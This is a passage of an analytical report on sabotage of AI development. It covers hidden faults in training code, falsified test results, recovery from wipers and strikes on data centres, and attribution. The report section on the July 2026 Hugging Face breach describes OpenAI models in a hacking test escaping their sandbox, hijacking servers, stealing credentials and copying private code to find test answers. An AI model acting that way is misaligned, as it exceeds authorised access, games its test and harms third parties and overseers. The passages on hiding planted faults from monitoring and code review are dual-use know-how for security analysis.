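ByteDance engineers have since looked for such errors in real training jobs. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found 18 incidents in 35 million chip-hours, and only three showed up as training failures. At that rate, a run on 10,000 chips would have one about every eight days. Ma and colleagues cite a similar estimate from Google, of one every week or two during the training of its Gemini models.

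In *SDCs in the Wild*, another ByteDance study, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors during training, changing 10% of the values inside a model by either 1% or 10%. The loss initially differed from that of an untouched run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

An error's effect on training depends partly on where it occurs. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that faults deliberately put into one part of the attention calculation, which relates the words in a text to one another, pushed the training of two small models persistently off course. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that an error might look like harmless noise, cause a brief spike in the loss or permanently change the weights. Repeating the latest training step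 whenever something looked wrong greatly reduced the harm in that study's models, which had up to 1.3 billion weights.

These results probably understate what a saboteur could do. A defective chip usually affects one machine and errs irregularly, so some of its errors cancel out. A planted bug can affect every machine in the same way at every step. But engineers can find a bug by reading the code, which wouldn't reveal a worn circuit.

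Searching for a fault can also waste more time than the fault itself. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers at ByteDance often spent days or weeks looking for software bugs when the real cause was a bad chip. In one case, they started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked in only some of them, at different steps each time. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective chips.

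Zheng's team estimate that if a faulty chip visibly disturbs the loss at only one step in 10,000, finding it through repeated replays would use almost three times as much compute as the full training run. A developer can avoid using most of that compute by replacing every suspect machine instead of searching for the exact cause. But replacing machines wouldn't help against a fault planted in code that they all run.

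### The ByteDance intern

Probably the best-known case of alleged sabotage inside an AI company also comes from ByteDance. Chen writes in the *South China Morning Post* that rumours spread on Chinese social media in October 2024 that an intern had seriously damaged the company's large language model. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with model training. According to Firstpost, it called claims of losses involving thousands of chips or millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated".

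ByteDance then sued the former intern in Beijing. TechNode (2024), citing a Chinese newspaper, reported that the company accused him of tampering with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. If those dates are right, the interference lasted two months at most. ByteDance said the tampering had disrupted a research project in one technology team but hadn't affected official projects or other business.

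ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The sum was unusually large for a case against an intern, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). The court agreed to hear the case, which doesn't mean it found the allegations true. How the company discovered the tampering and how the lawsuit ended don't seem to have been widely reported.

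The intern was evidently a capable researcher. That December, Yicai Global reported that a paper listing him first among five authors had won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers need to change experimental code to do their jobs, so a company can't treat every such change as suspicious.

If the allegations are true, one person with an ordinary job disrupted a project at a leading AI company for weeks, and a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit someone in a similar position. But the harm ByteDance acknowledges was small, and the damages it claimed were a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model, although a damages claim may not match the real loss. More people watch a frontier training run than a research project, so the case is weak evidence that an intern could do lasting harm to a frontier run.

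It is also an unreliable guide to how a state's agent would behave. An aggrieved employee may act rashly, whereas an agent could make smaller changes planned by specialists at home. The known cases may be the clumsy ones, because companies can only dismiss the saboteurs they discover.

### fast16, a precedent for corrupting results

SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), by the research arm of a security company, describes malware from 2005 built to corrupt other people's calculations. It altered certain programs as a computer loaded them, using 101 rules for finding and changing pieces of code. Most of the changes were ordinary for malware, but one inserted arithmetic that rescaled numbers inside the program, so the calculation would finish as usual but give a wrong answer.

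To work out what the malware was for, SentinelLABS compared its rules with a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more rules. The strongest matches were three engineering and simulation programs used for crash tests, structural analysis and environmental modelling.

An engineer could have exposed the sabotage by repeating a calculation on a separate computer. The malware could copy itself to other machines on the network, so a second computer was more likely to give the same wrong answer. It also checked for common security products and didn't install itself where it found one.

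The evidence points to a state, probably the United States or an ally. The name fast16 appears in a leaked list that US National Security Agency operators used to avoid interfering with other hacking tools. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) concludes that the malware was probably American and that it was used against Iran before the better-known Stuxnet attack. Reversemode (2026), an analyst who examined the routine aimed at physics simulations, thinks it plausible that Iran relied on LS-DYNA, one of the three programs. SentinelLABS, however, hasn't identified every program the malware targeted and names no confirmed victim.

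fast16 is good evidence that a well-resourced attacker wanted to corrupt results while leaving the machines running, and had the skill to try it. There is no public evidence of how much delay it caused, if any. It did stay hidden from the public for a very long time. Somebody uploaded its main file to a public malware-scanning service nearly a decade before SentinelLABS wrote about it, and almost none of the scanners flagged it.

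AI training is probably harder to sabotage with small numerical errors than an engineering simulation is. An engineer may use a simulation's result directly, so an error in it can end up in a design. A training run makes hundreds of thousands of small adjustments to the model, and later ones can correct earlier ones. The developer also monitors the loss throughout.

### How a developer could find a planted fault

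A developer can predict a large run's loss by training a series of smaller models, fitting a curve to their losses and extending it to the size of the large one. A loss well above the curve suggests that something is wrong. If normal runs differ from the curve by 1%, a fault that raises the loss by less than that will go unnoticed. The prediction also has to allow for planned changes during the run, such as the K2 Team's new mix of data, which raised the loss.

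A much larger fault can go unnoticed if it was already in the code when the developer trained the small models, because the prediction based on those models then includes the fault's effect. Comparing the full run with the prediction works best for catching errors that appear only at full scale. Wan and colleagues write that small tests can miss such errors entirely.

The developer can also repeat part of the run from a checkpoint. ByteDance does this after some engineering changes to verify that the new losses match the old ones bit for bit. The test requires deterministic training, in which the same calculation always gives the same result. Without it, even a change in how data travels between machines can alter the loss. Zheng and colleagues found that deterministic training changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

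A deterministic replay can reveal an error of almost any size if the original run didn't have it. If the fault was there from the start, both runs produce the same wrong results. A replay also can't verify a change that is supposed to alter the results, such as a new learning rate, because the losses shouldn't match. It would miss tampering hidden in such a change, however large the tampering was.

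Lei and colleagues' system makes a similar check during the run by comparing calculations that should agree. It was designed to find faulty chips, but it also caught a software bug that wrote data to the wrong place in memory, because the bug made the results disagree. The system would not detect a planted error that gave the same result every time.

Code review can catch a fault of any size, but only if the change looks wrong, and a harmful setting may be a single plausible number. The number of changes to one run is manageable. Wan's team report that engineers updated the code or data 20 times in three months during one large job at ByteDance and 31 times in one month during another.

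Faulty code still reached both jobs, and ByteDance's system had to undo changes 26 times. Those faults were noticed because they made jobs hang, slow down or fail, so a change that only raised the loss slightly might well have stayed in the code. ByteDance keeps a record of every modification, which would help an investigator once somebody became suspicious.

A stronger test is for a second team to write its own code and compare results. This works only if the attacker hasn't reached both teams, and fast16's designers evidently worried about such a check. Nobody is likely to train a frontier model twice for this, but two teams could each train a small one.

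Chance differences between training runs can hide a small amount of damage. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the same model twice on healthy hardware, changing only the random order of the data, and the scores on three tests differed by 1.3, 1.6 and 2.5 percentage points. A developer who compared a suspect run with a single clean one could easily miss harm of a point or two, though repeating the comparison with different random orders would help.

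### How much damage can stay hidden

A small rise in the loss can represent a lot of wasted compute. Suppose that the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, which is about the rate that Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models in 2020. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by only 3.4%. If tampering leaves the final loss higher than it should be by a fraction *x*, the share of the run that it has wasted is

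1 − (1 + *x*)^−20,

where 20 is 1 divided by 0.05. The table applies this to a run of 100 days.

| Rise in final loss caused by tampering | Training time wasted |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4 days |
| 0.5% | 9 days |
| 1% | 18 days |
| 2% | 33 days |
| 5% | 62 days |

These figures are rough, because the rate varies between models and a developer that finds the fault may recover some of the lost progress. They suggest a saboteur could waste two or three weeks with a fault that many developers would overlook. Wasting two months would take a rise of almost 5%, which a developer with good predictions should notice long before the run ends.

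A smaller fault can cause the same delay only if it lasts much longer. A bug that wastes 5% of the compute wastes five days of a 100-day run. To cause a two-month delay, it would have to persist through 1,200 days of training. Spreading it to ten projects at once would waste ten times as much compute but wouldn't delay the developer ten times as long, because all ten would lose 5% of their compute at the same time. A bug that wasted half the compute would cause a two-month delay in only 120 days, but engineers would probably start looking for the cause within days.

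A single hidden bug therefore seems unlikely to cause anything like the 40% slowdown that Dean forecasts for December 2027. The attackers would need many small bugs, or a steady supply of larger ones to replace those engineers found.

As with poisoned data, finding a small fault late can lead to a large loss of training time. If a developer discovers on day 90 that a bug has been wasting 5% of its training time and starts again, it loses all 90 days, although the bug itself wasted fewer than five. Starting again is less likely with faulty code than with poisoned data, because a good record of changes shows when the fault was introduced. The developer can also fix the code and continue training from the current weights.

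### False test results and abandoned ideas

A saboteur could also mislead the developers without altering the model. Developers use test results to choose between settings, and the differences may be small. If someone had altered the K2 Team's test code to reverse the results behind its choice of batch size, the team might have used the worse setting for its entire main run. By the estimate above, a choice that raises the loss by 1% wastes 18 days in every 100.

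To get a team to choose a bad setting, a saboteur would only have to change a few numbers in a small trial. Nothing in the main run would look wrong, because the team would be using the setting it had chosen. False scores are less likely to hide large differences in performance, since developers run several tests and outsiders run their own after release. A developer that suspects its test code can also repeat the tests on saved models at little cost.

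The more serious exception is a promising research idea that sabotage makes look like a failure. On the same assumption about scaling, a new method that halved the compute a model needs would lower the loss in a small trial by about 3.4%. A saboteur who cancelled out that improvement in one trial could make the method seem useless. This could go unnoticed because researchers expect many new ideas to fail and have no earlier result to compare with. The developer would then go on using twice as much compute as necessary until somebody tried the idea again.

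However, the saboteur would need to know that the idea was good before the developer did, perhaps because the saboteur's own country had already tested it. Researchers who believe in an idea often try several versions, so spoiling one trial might not be enough. Other companies may discover the same method and publish it, or release a model priced so low that the developer suspects a new method. The saboteur would also have trouble telling whether the attack had worked, because the researchers might have dropped the idea anyway.

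## How fast does a developer recover from destroyed compute?

How long a developer takes to get working compute again after an open attack depends mostly on what the attacker has destroyed.

| What the attacker does | What the developer still has | What it must restore or replace |
|---|---|---|
| Erases software and checkpoints | Chips, building, staff, and any copies the attacker couldn't reach | Operating systems, code, data, and training done since the last surviving copy |
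| Disables hardware through its firmware, the built-in software that makes a device start and run | Building, staff, copies elsewhere, and chips that may still be sound | The firmware, or whole circuit boards if nobody can reload it |
| Wrecks the site | Copies elsewhere, the staff if nobody was hurt, and perhaps some machines | Chips, power and cooling equipment, and often the building |

A team that lost every checkpoint could repeat a 100-day run in about 100 days, because its staff would still know what they learned from the experiments that went into planning it. If the team had copies of its checkpoints elsewhere, it would lose far less. The K2 Team's checkpoints, for example, would be only about 80 minutes apart in a 100-day run of 450,000 steps. A checkpoint for a model with 375 billion weights might take up 5 terabytes, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, and a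 10-gigabit line could transfer it in little more than an hour. Finding somewhere to run it would be harder.

### Recoveries from wipers

The best-documented recoveries from wipers, which are malware that erases data, come from outside AI. On 15 August 2012, a wiper called Shamoon erased files on about 30,000 workstations at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Eleven days later, Aramco announced that it had restored its main internal network services. Oil production had continued because it ran on separate systems.

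The full recovery seems to have taken much longer. CNN reported in 2015 that Aramco took five months to bring its rebuilt network back online. Chris Kubecka, a security consultant who helped with the rebuilding, said the company sent people to factories in South-East Asia to buy 50,000 hard drives and paid extra to get them ahead of other buyers. So even an attack on software can lead the victim to buy new hardware, perhaps because new drives are easier to trust than old ones.

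In June 2017, NotPetya, a wiper that spread from a Ukrainian accounting program, hit the Danish shipping company Maersk. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that would normally take six months. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

Maersk also came close to a much slower recovery. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, the company kept about 150 copies of the records that controlled who could log in to its network, on servers that synchronised with one another. NotPetya wiped every copy it could reach. One survived in Ghana, where a power cut had knocked the server offline before the attack. A developer could likewise lose every copy of its checkpoints if they were all reachable from the same administrator's account.

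An AI cluster might be quicker to reinstall than Maersk's network, because thousands of its servers are identical. But the servers have to work in sync during training, so engineers would need to find and fix the few that came back faulty before training could run at full speed. Someone with enough access to erase a cluster might also have altered the code months earlier, and a developer that suspected this would want to check its backups before using them. Hidden tampering, or just the fear of it, could therefore slow recovery from an open attack.

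On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of the American satellite company Viasat's modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe by overwriting their internal memory. Viasat found no damage to the electronics and said a factory reset could revive the modems, but it shipped almost 30,000 replacements by the end of March. The attack also cut the German manufacturer Enercon's remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept running, but Enercon needed almost eight weeks to reconnect about 95% of them.

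A developer's servers are in a few buildings staffed by technicians, unlike Viasat's modems, which were scattered across a continent. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, eight to a server, and a technician needs half an hour to reload each server's firmware. Fifty technicians could reload all 12,500 servers in about 16 working days. If only the manufacturer could repair the damaged firmware, the developer would have to wait for new boards, much as it would if the old ones had been bombed.

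### The Gulf strikes

On 1 March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*.

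The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centers seem to have put surprisingly few machines out of action. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech report, relays details from an internal Amazon document that Business Insider obtained. In the building with the worst reported damage, 14 racks of servers were out of action and five more were affected, though that may have been an early count. Water had also got in and the cooling had failed, so workers had to dry and repair the building and arrange safe access with the authorities before customers could return. More drones disrupted the Bahrain sites later in March, and the wartime closure of the Strait of Hormuz made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment.

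Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centres that are meant to keep customers running if one zone fails. The Bahrain region lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took down the whole region. On 15 September, Amazon said it couldn't restore access to Bahrain or to anything stored only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). It had tried every option for recovering what Bahrain's customers hadn't moved in time.

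The sites had still not fully recovered in late October, nearly eight months after the first strikes. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Amazon was replacing equipment in the UAE and would give an update "in the coming months". For Bahrain, Amazon promised only further news in early 2027.

Many customers recovered far sooner than the buildings did. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that everything was working again, according to Centrum.cz. Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that by September, most of Amazon's customers had resumed work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

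Amazon started advising customers to leave its Bahrain region after the damage in March, and Khaleej Times reports that most had done so by the time the second zone failed in April. If Iran had disabled both zones on the same night, customers with no copies of their data outside Bahrain would have had no chance to make any.

### The Yandex strikes

In October 2026, Ukraine answered Russian attacks on its own data centres by striking three that belonged to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Drones hit Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites shut down completely. Yandex uses supercomputers at both sites to train language models, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir. The two at Sasovo together contain 2,688 Nvidia A100 chips, according to the 2021 specifications in Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026).

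Early reports suggested a disaster for Russian AI. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* judged from the size of the fire at Sasovo that the machines had little chance of surviving. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), an investigation by the outlet T-Invariant reported that Yandex cooled its servers with outside air, which had supposedly carried soot into the racks and caused short circuits. T-Invariant said that cleaning the servers could take up to six months and that replacing ruined A100s would take years because of sanctions.

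On 26 October, however, Yandex said that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) reported that Yandex gave no date for switching them back on. Yandex has an interest in playing down its losses, but the early reports were largely guesses about machines that outsiders couldn't inspect. If Yandex is telling the truth, the strikes took its training machines out of use for at least two weeks but didn't destroy them, so the estimate of a years-long recovery wouldn't apply.

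According to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026), Yandex said it restored key cloud services on 23 October, about two weeks after the first strike, and that the platform was fully back to normal on 19 November, after six weeks. Yandex recovered 97.16% of customers' cloud data. The remaining 2.84% was on badly damaged equipment and had no backups on the platform.

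Yandex recovered partly by opening a new cloud zone elsewhere. This took its engineers 13 days, when it would normally take months, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). The six weeks is therefore the time it took to restore service, and repairing the damaged buildings may take longer. Amazon's customers and Yandex's cloud were both running again well before anyone could expect the damage to be repaired.

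### What sets the replacement time for a frontier cluster

A frontier developer would find it harder to move. Anthropic and Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana has the computing power of about 471,000 high-end processors, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, and draws about 751 megawatts. If an A100 does about a third of the work of the newer H100 chip, Project Rainier is more than 500 times as powerful as the two Yandex machines at Sasovo combined. Yandex could load its machines onto trucks, but Project Rainier's owners would struggle to find another building with enough power and cooling, even if every chip survived an attack.

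If the chips were destroyed, the developer would have to buy new ones in a market that is already short of them. A supercomputer specialist quoted in UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* mentions a global backlog for chips and other components. A rich developer might pay to be supplied first, as Aramco did for hard drives. A government could also give it other companies' chips, as the White House plans to do in AI 2027. A war over Taiwan would make replacing chips much harder for American developers, since most of their AI chips come from there.

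Export controls can make recovery from the same attack take far longer in one country than in another. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and an AI developer, says restricted chip imports are the main reason Russian developers are six to nine months behind American and Chinese ones, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Martin cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that the gap is as much as three to five years. Russia has little hope of buying modern replacements from Nvidia, and Tom's Hardware expected Yandex to turn to Chinese infrastructure if it lost its A100s.

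Even a friendly country's access to chips can change. Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, can buy advanced American chips without an export licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). After that, they'll have to apply for approval unless they have become American companies or the US government changes the rule, so an attack in May 2027 could delay them longer than the same attack in March.

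Construction time varies widely. xAI says it built its first cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, but it started with an empty factory and used gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid. Replacing electrical equipment can take far longer. In 2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, about two and a half years. A developer whose substation survived could therefore recover much sooner than one that needed a new transformer and had no spare.

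Ordinary data centres may not help much. Racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and many older buildings can't provide that cooling or enough electricity without major work. Builders in the Gulf are also waiting for equipment because so many data centres are under construction worldwide, according to EnterpriseAM.

The quickest way to replace a destroyed cluster is to use chips that are already running. Developers need a lot of chips to answer customers' requests, and they could divert some of these to training if they were willing to lose business. Yandex already switches servers to training on a small scale at night, when fewer people use its services, according to CNews. Chips spread over many cities would be less useful for one big training run than the same number in one place, but they would work well for many smaller experiments.

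Governments can also require data centres to set aside spare capacity. On 2 November, Vladimir Putin ordered commercial data centres in Russia to reserve 10% of their capacity for approved services during internet shutdowns and attacks, according to Vedomosti. The order is meant to keep essential websites running, but a government could make a similar rule to protect an AI project.

A developer also loses more when more of its compute is in one place. In the AI 2027 scenario, destroying the Tianwan site in early 2027 would still leave DeepCent with most of China's compute, though perhaps without any single cluster big enough for its next model. EnterpriseAM reports that the UAE is considering spreading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country. That would make each site a less valuable target than a single campus, but it would also make it harder to use all the chips for one training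 run.

The estimates below are rough guesses at how long a frontier developer would need to regain its former training speed. They assume that it has clean copies of its work and that nobody attacks it again.

| Situation | Time needed | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A wiper has erased the cluster | 1–4 weeks | Aramco and Maersk restored their main systems in 10 or 11 days |
| Firmware has failed, but technicians can reload it | 2–8 weeks | Enercon took almost eight weeks, with turbines far apart |
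| The site is a wreck, but a suitable cluster is free elsewhere | Days to weeks | Careem moved overnight; Yandex opened a cloud zone in 13 days |
| The site is a wreck, no cluster is free, but chips are on sale | 4 months to over a year | xAI built in 122 days; Amazon's sites were still in trouble after nearly eight months |
| The site is a wreck, and the developer can't legally buy new chips | A year or more | No clear case, since Yandex says its A100s survived |

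### Counting what an attack destroys

Analysts pay so much attention to physical attack partly because buildings and chips are easy to count. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes a model of national AI capability developed at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories. The model starts with a single cabinet of AI servers and the electricity and cooling water it needs. It then adds cabinets up into data centres, and data centres into a national total in zettaFLOPS (one zettaFLOPS is a billion trillion calculations a second). A country also needs training data and skilled workers.

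So far the model is a diagram of causes and effects, without a simulation. When demand for a resource such as water or chips outgrows the supply, the country invests in more, and the new supply arrives after a delay. Rivals can try to slow this process at any point. Some resources take longer to replace than others, so an attacker should consider which one is limiting the country. If a country has more chips than it can power, destroying some of them might barely slow it, while destroying a power station could delay it by years.

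Clancy and Naugle propose measuring a country's AI power by its compute for running AI and by how many frontier models it has in the newest generation, the last three generations and overall. They cite Iran's strikes on Amazon as an example of direct attack. They leave data poisoning and tampering with the chip supply for later versions, though they suggest "aggregate modifiers" might represent them.

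In the paper's model, a cabinet holds 32 chips and provides 128 petaFLOPS, so destroying 14 cabinets removes 448 chips and about 1.8 exaFLOPS. Nobody could do the same calculation for a poisoned dataset, because the victim would still have all its chips and its weakened model would still count as one frontier model. That is probably why the paper left poisoning until later. An analyst who relied on counts of chips, FLOPS and frontier models would miss covert degradation completely, however long it delayed the victim.

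That doesn't justify assuming the missing damage is large. The 250-document experiments concerned backdoors, not general ability, though Help Net Security infers from them that contaminating a rival's training data is a cheap form of sabotage.

The amount of hardware destroyed can also be a poor guide to how long an overt attack will delay its victim. Those 448 chips would be about a tenth of 1% of the chips at Project Rainier. Amazon's internal document listed only 14 dead racks in a building that had taken a direct hit, yet the company was still repairing its Emirati sites months later. In Russia, drones put three supercomputers out of use and, if Yandex is right, destroyed none of their chips.

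## Can the victim tell who attacked, and how does it respond?

Radar and satellites can usually show who fired a missile. An attack with wiper malware is just as obvious to the victim, but it is harder to trace because it may arrive through hijacked computers in several countries, and nobody has to claim it. A hidden bug is the hardest to trace, since the victim has to find it before looking for the attacker.

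Even an overt attack can be hard to attribute. On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais in Saudi Arabia and briefly cut the country's oil output by about half. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack, the United States blamed Iran, and Iran denied it. UN investigators later concluded that the Houthis hadn't launched it. The United States responded with sanctions and extra troops, and Reuters reported a secret American cyberattack on Iran, but the United States didn't strike openly. A state could try to wreck a rival's data centre in the same way, using cheap drones and an ally willing to claim responsibility.

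### How investigators trace a cyberattack

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe attribution as work done at several levels. Technicians establish how the attackers got in and what they did. Analysts then piece together the wider operation, including its targets and the resources it needed. Finally, political leaders decide who was responsible and how sure they have to be before they act.

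Technical traces of an attack include reused code, the servers the attackers worked from, and their occasional mistakes, such as forgetting to hide an internet address. Intelligence agencies may also have an informant, intercepted messages, or access to the attacker's network. Motive helps narrow the list of suspects.

All of this is harder to use against covert degradation. A company's records may show which account changed the training code, but the account could belong to a bribed employee or to an innocent one whose password somebody stole. Neither possibility identifies the government behind the change. Anyone could have posted a poisoned comment on a public website, and the site may have deleted its access logs by the time a developer trains on the text. Motive doesn't help much either, because in a race between two countries the rival always has one, whether or not it carried out the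 attack.

### Sony Pictures and the Winter Olympics

On 24 November 2014, malware wiped computers at Sony Pictures, and an unknown group calling itself the Guardians of Peace took credit. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December, 25 days later. Investigators had found that the malware's code and deletion methods resembled those of earlier North Korean malware, and that it contained internet addresses that known North Korean systems had contacted. North Korea also had a motive, because Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un.

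Some security researchers doubted that North Korea was responsible, and one company suspected a former employee. In January 2015, the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had begun breaking into North Korean networks in 2010. That would explain why American officials were so confident but released little of their evidence. A government can be sure who attacked it and still be unable to prove it to others without revealing its sources.

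President Obama called North Korea's open destruction of an American company's computers cyber-vandalism, not an act of war, and promised a proportional response. The acknowledged response was financial sanctions on three North Korean organisations and ten people, which he imposed on 2 January 2015.

The people behind the wiper Olympic Destroyer went to much more trouble to mislead investigators. It knocked out Wi-Fi and the ticketing website during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, though technicians had the main systems working again by the next morning. Security companies soon noticed that it resembled North Korean malware in some ways and Chinese malware in others.

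In March, the security company Kaspersky showed that one of the best clues was forged. Part of the file listed the programming tools used to build it, and this list matched a North Korean wiper. But the rest of the file had been built with newer tools than those listed. Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, made progress by largely ignoring the file's code. He followed related phishing documents and servers to a web address used in the 2016 Russian hacking of American election systems.

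The false traces don't seem to have fooled American intelligence agencies for long. The *Washington Post* reported on 24 February 2018 that the agencies blamed Russian military intelligence. A formal accusation came only on 19 October 2020, when American prosecutors charged six Russian officers. The false traces did more to confuse the public discussion, which still helps an attacker whose victim wants allies to join in sanctions.

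If AI makes it easy to imitate another country's code, as Wildeford and Delaney expect, investigators will have to rely more on evidence from servers, payments and human sources. An attacker can forge that evidence too, but must prepare well in advance.

### A break-in by AI agents

An attack can also happen without anyone ordering it, as in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

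| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Staff link suspicious network activity to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software server |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into its production systems | |
| 16 July | Announces the breach without knowing who did it | Asks Hugging Face whether the breach has affected OpenAI |
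| 19 July | | Detects more suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | Learns that OpenAI's models were probably responsible | Connects its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models did it |

Hugging Face learned much about the attack but did not find the attacker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. The intrusion ran from a swarm of short-lived computing environments, with instructions sent through public services. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole intrusion, but not which model the agent used, or even whether that model was hosted by a company or was one that anybody could download and run.

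Hugging Face learned who was responsible because OpenAI contacted it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys while investigating its own network and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because somebody had used them in the breach. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates its conclusion that its findings and the breach were "likely related" to that day, 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. This was much faster than the public attribution of the Sony or Olympic attacks, but only because the organisation responsible helped, which a hostile state wouldn't have done.

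Reasoning from motive could easily have led to the wrong culprit here. Agents had uploaded a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and copied four private code repositories from Hugging Face, which supplies models and data to much of the AI industry. A state preparing to poison other people's models might do the same. Hugging Face checked its public models and software packages for tampering and found none. One of its employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

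A government investigating a similar breach at one of its own AI companies would have to establish whose agents had broken in, whether the company running them had intended the break-in, and whether a state had told the company to do it. Hugging Face had no particular reason to doubt OpenAI's explanation, but Chinese officials might doubt the same explanation if the victim were DeepSeek.

A rival government could also find reasons for suspicion in the record. OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June that a hacking test was behind the suspicious activity, and decided it didn't need stopping. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI commissioned an independent analysis from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's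 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An innocent company could have done all of this, but it would still be hard to convince a rival government that nobody had intended the attack.

The breach also gives a guilty state a better excuse. Before July 2026, a government that blamed an attack on a runaway AI experiment would have sounded ridiculous, but now it can point to a real example. Other states may also not believe a state that really has lost control of an agent. A text published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that major powers could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

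### Why secrecy may keep a conflict small

A government may have a reason to stay quiet about an attack when it can't prove who did it, but it may also choose to stay quiet when it knows. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rival governments sometimes cooperate to hide a fight from everyone else.

Carson's examples include the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones from November 1950. The Soviet Union disguised their nationality and restricted where they could fly. American leaders knew from intelligence that the pilots were there but didn't publicise it, because an angry public might have demanded a wider war. He argues that secrecy spares leaders pressure from their own hawks and shows each side that the other wants to keep the conflict limited.

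Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich point out in *Grey is the New Black* (2018) that many covert operations are open secrets. They argue that this "implausible deniability" can still be useful to a state. The Russian soldiers without insignia who seized Crimea in 2014 fooled few governments, but Russia's denials created enough uncertainty to complicate the response. Official admission often matters more than secrecy.

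The theory suggests that the victim of an attack on AI can ignore it if the public doesn't know about it. If the American government discovered a Chinese bug in a training run, it could complain privately, plant a bug of its own or have the developer remove the Chinese one. It would have fewer choices if drones set fire to a data centre on live television.

Governments and their armed forces kept the Korean secret, but a sabotaged training run belongs to a company. Hugging Face announced its breach within days, before anyone knew who was responsible. Companies listed on American stock exchanges generally have four business days to disclose a cyberattack once they decide that it matters to investors, although the attorney general can delay disclosure on national security grounds. Staff also talk, as the rumours about the ByteDance intern showed. Secrecy may therefore give leaders a few weeks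 to think, but they can't count on it lasting.

### When secrecy makes things worse

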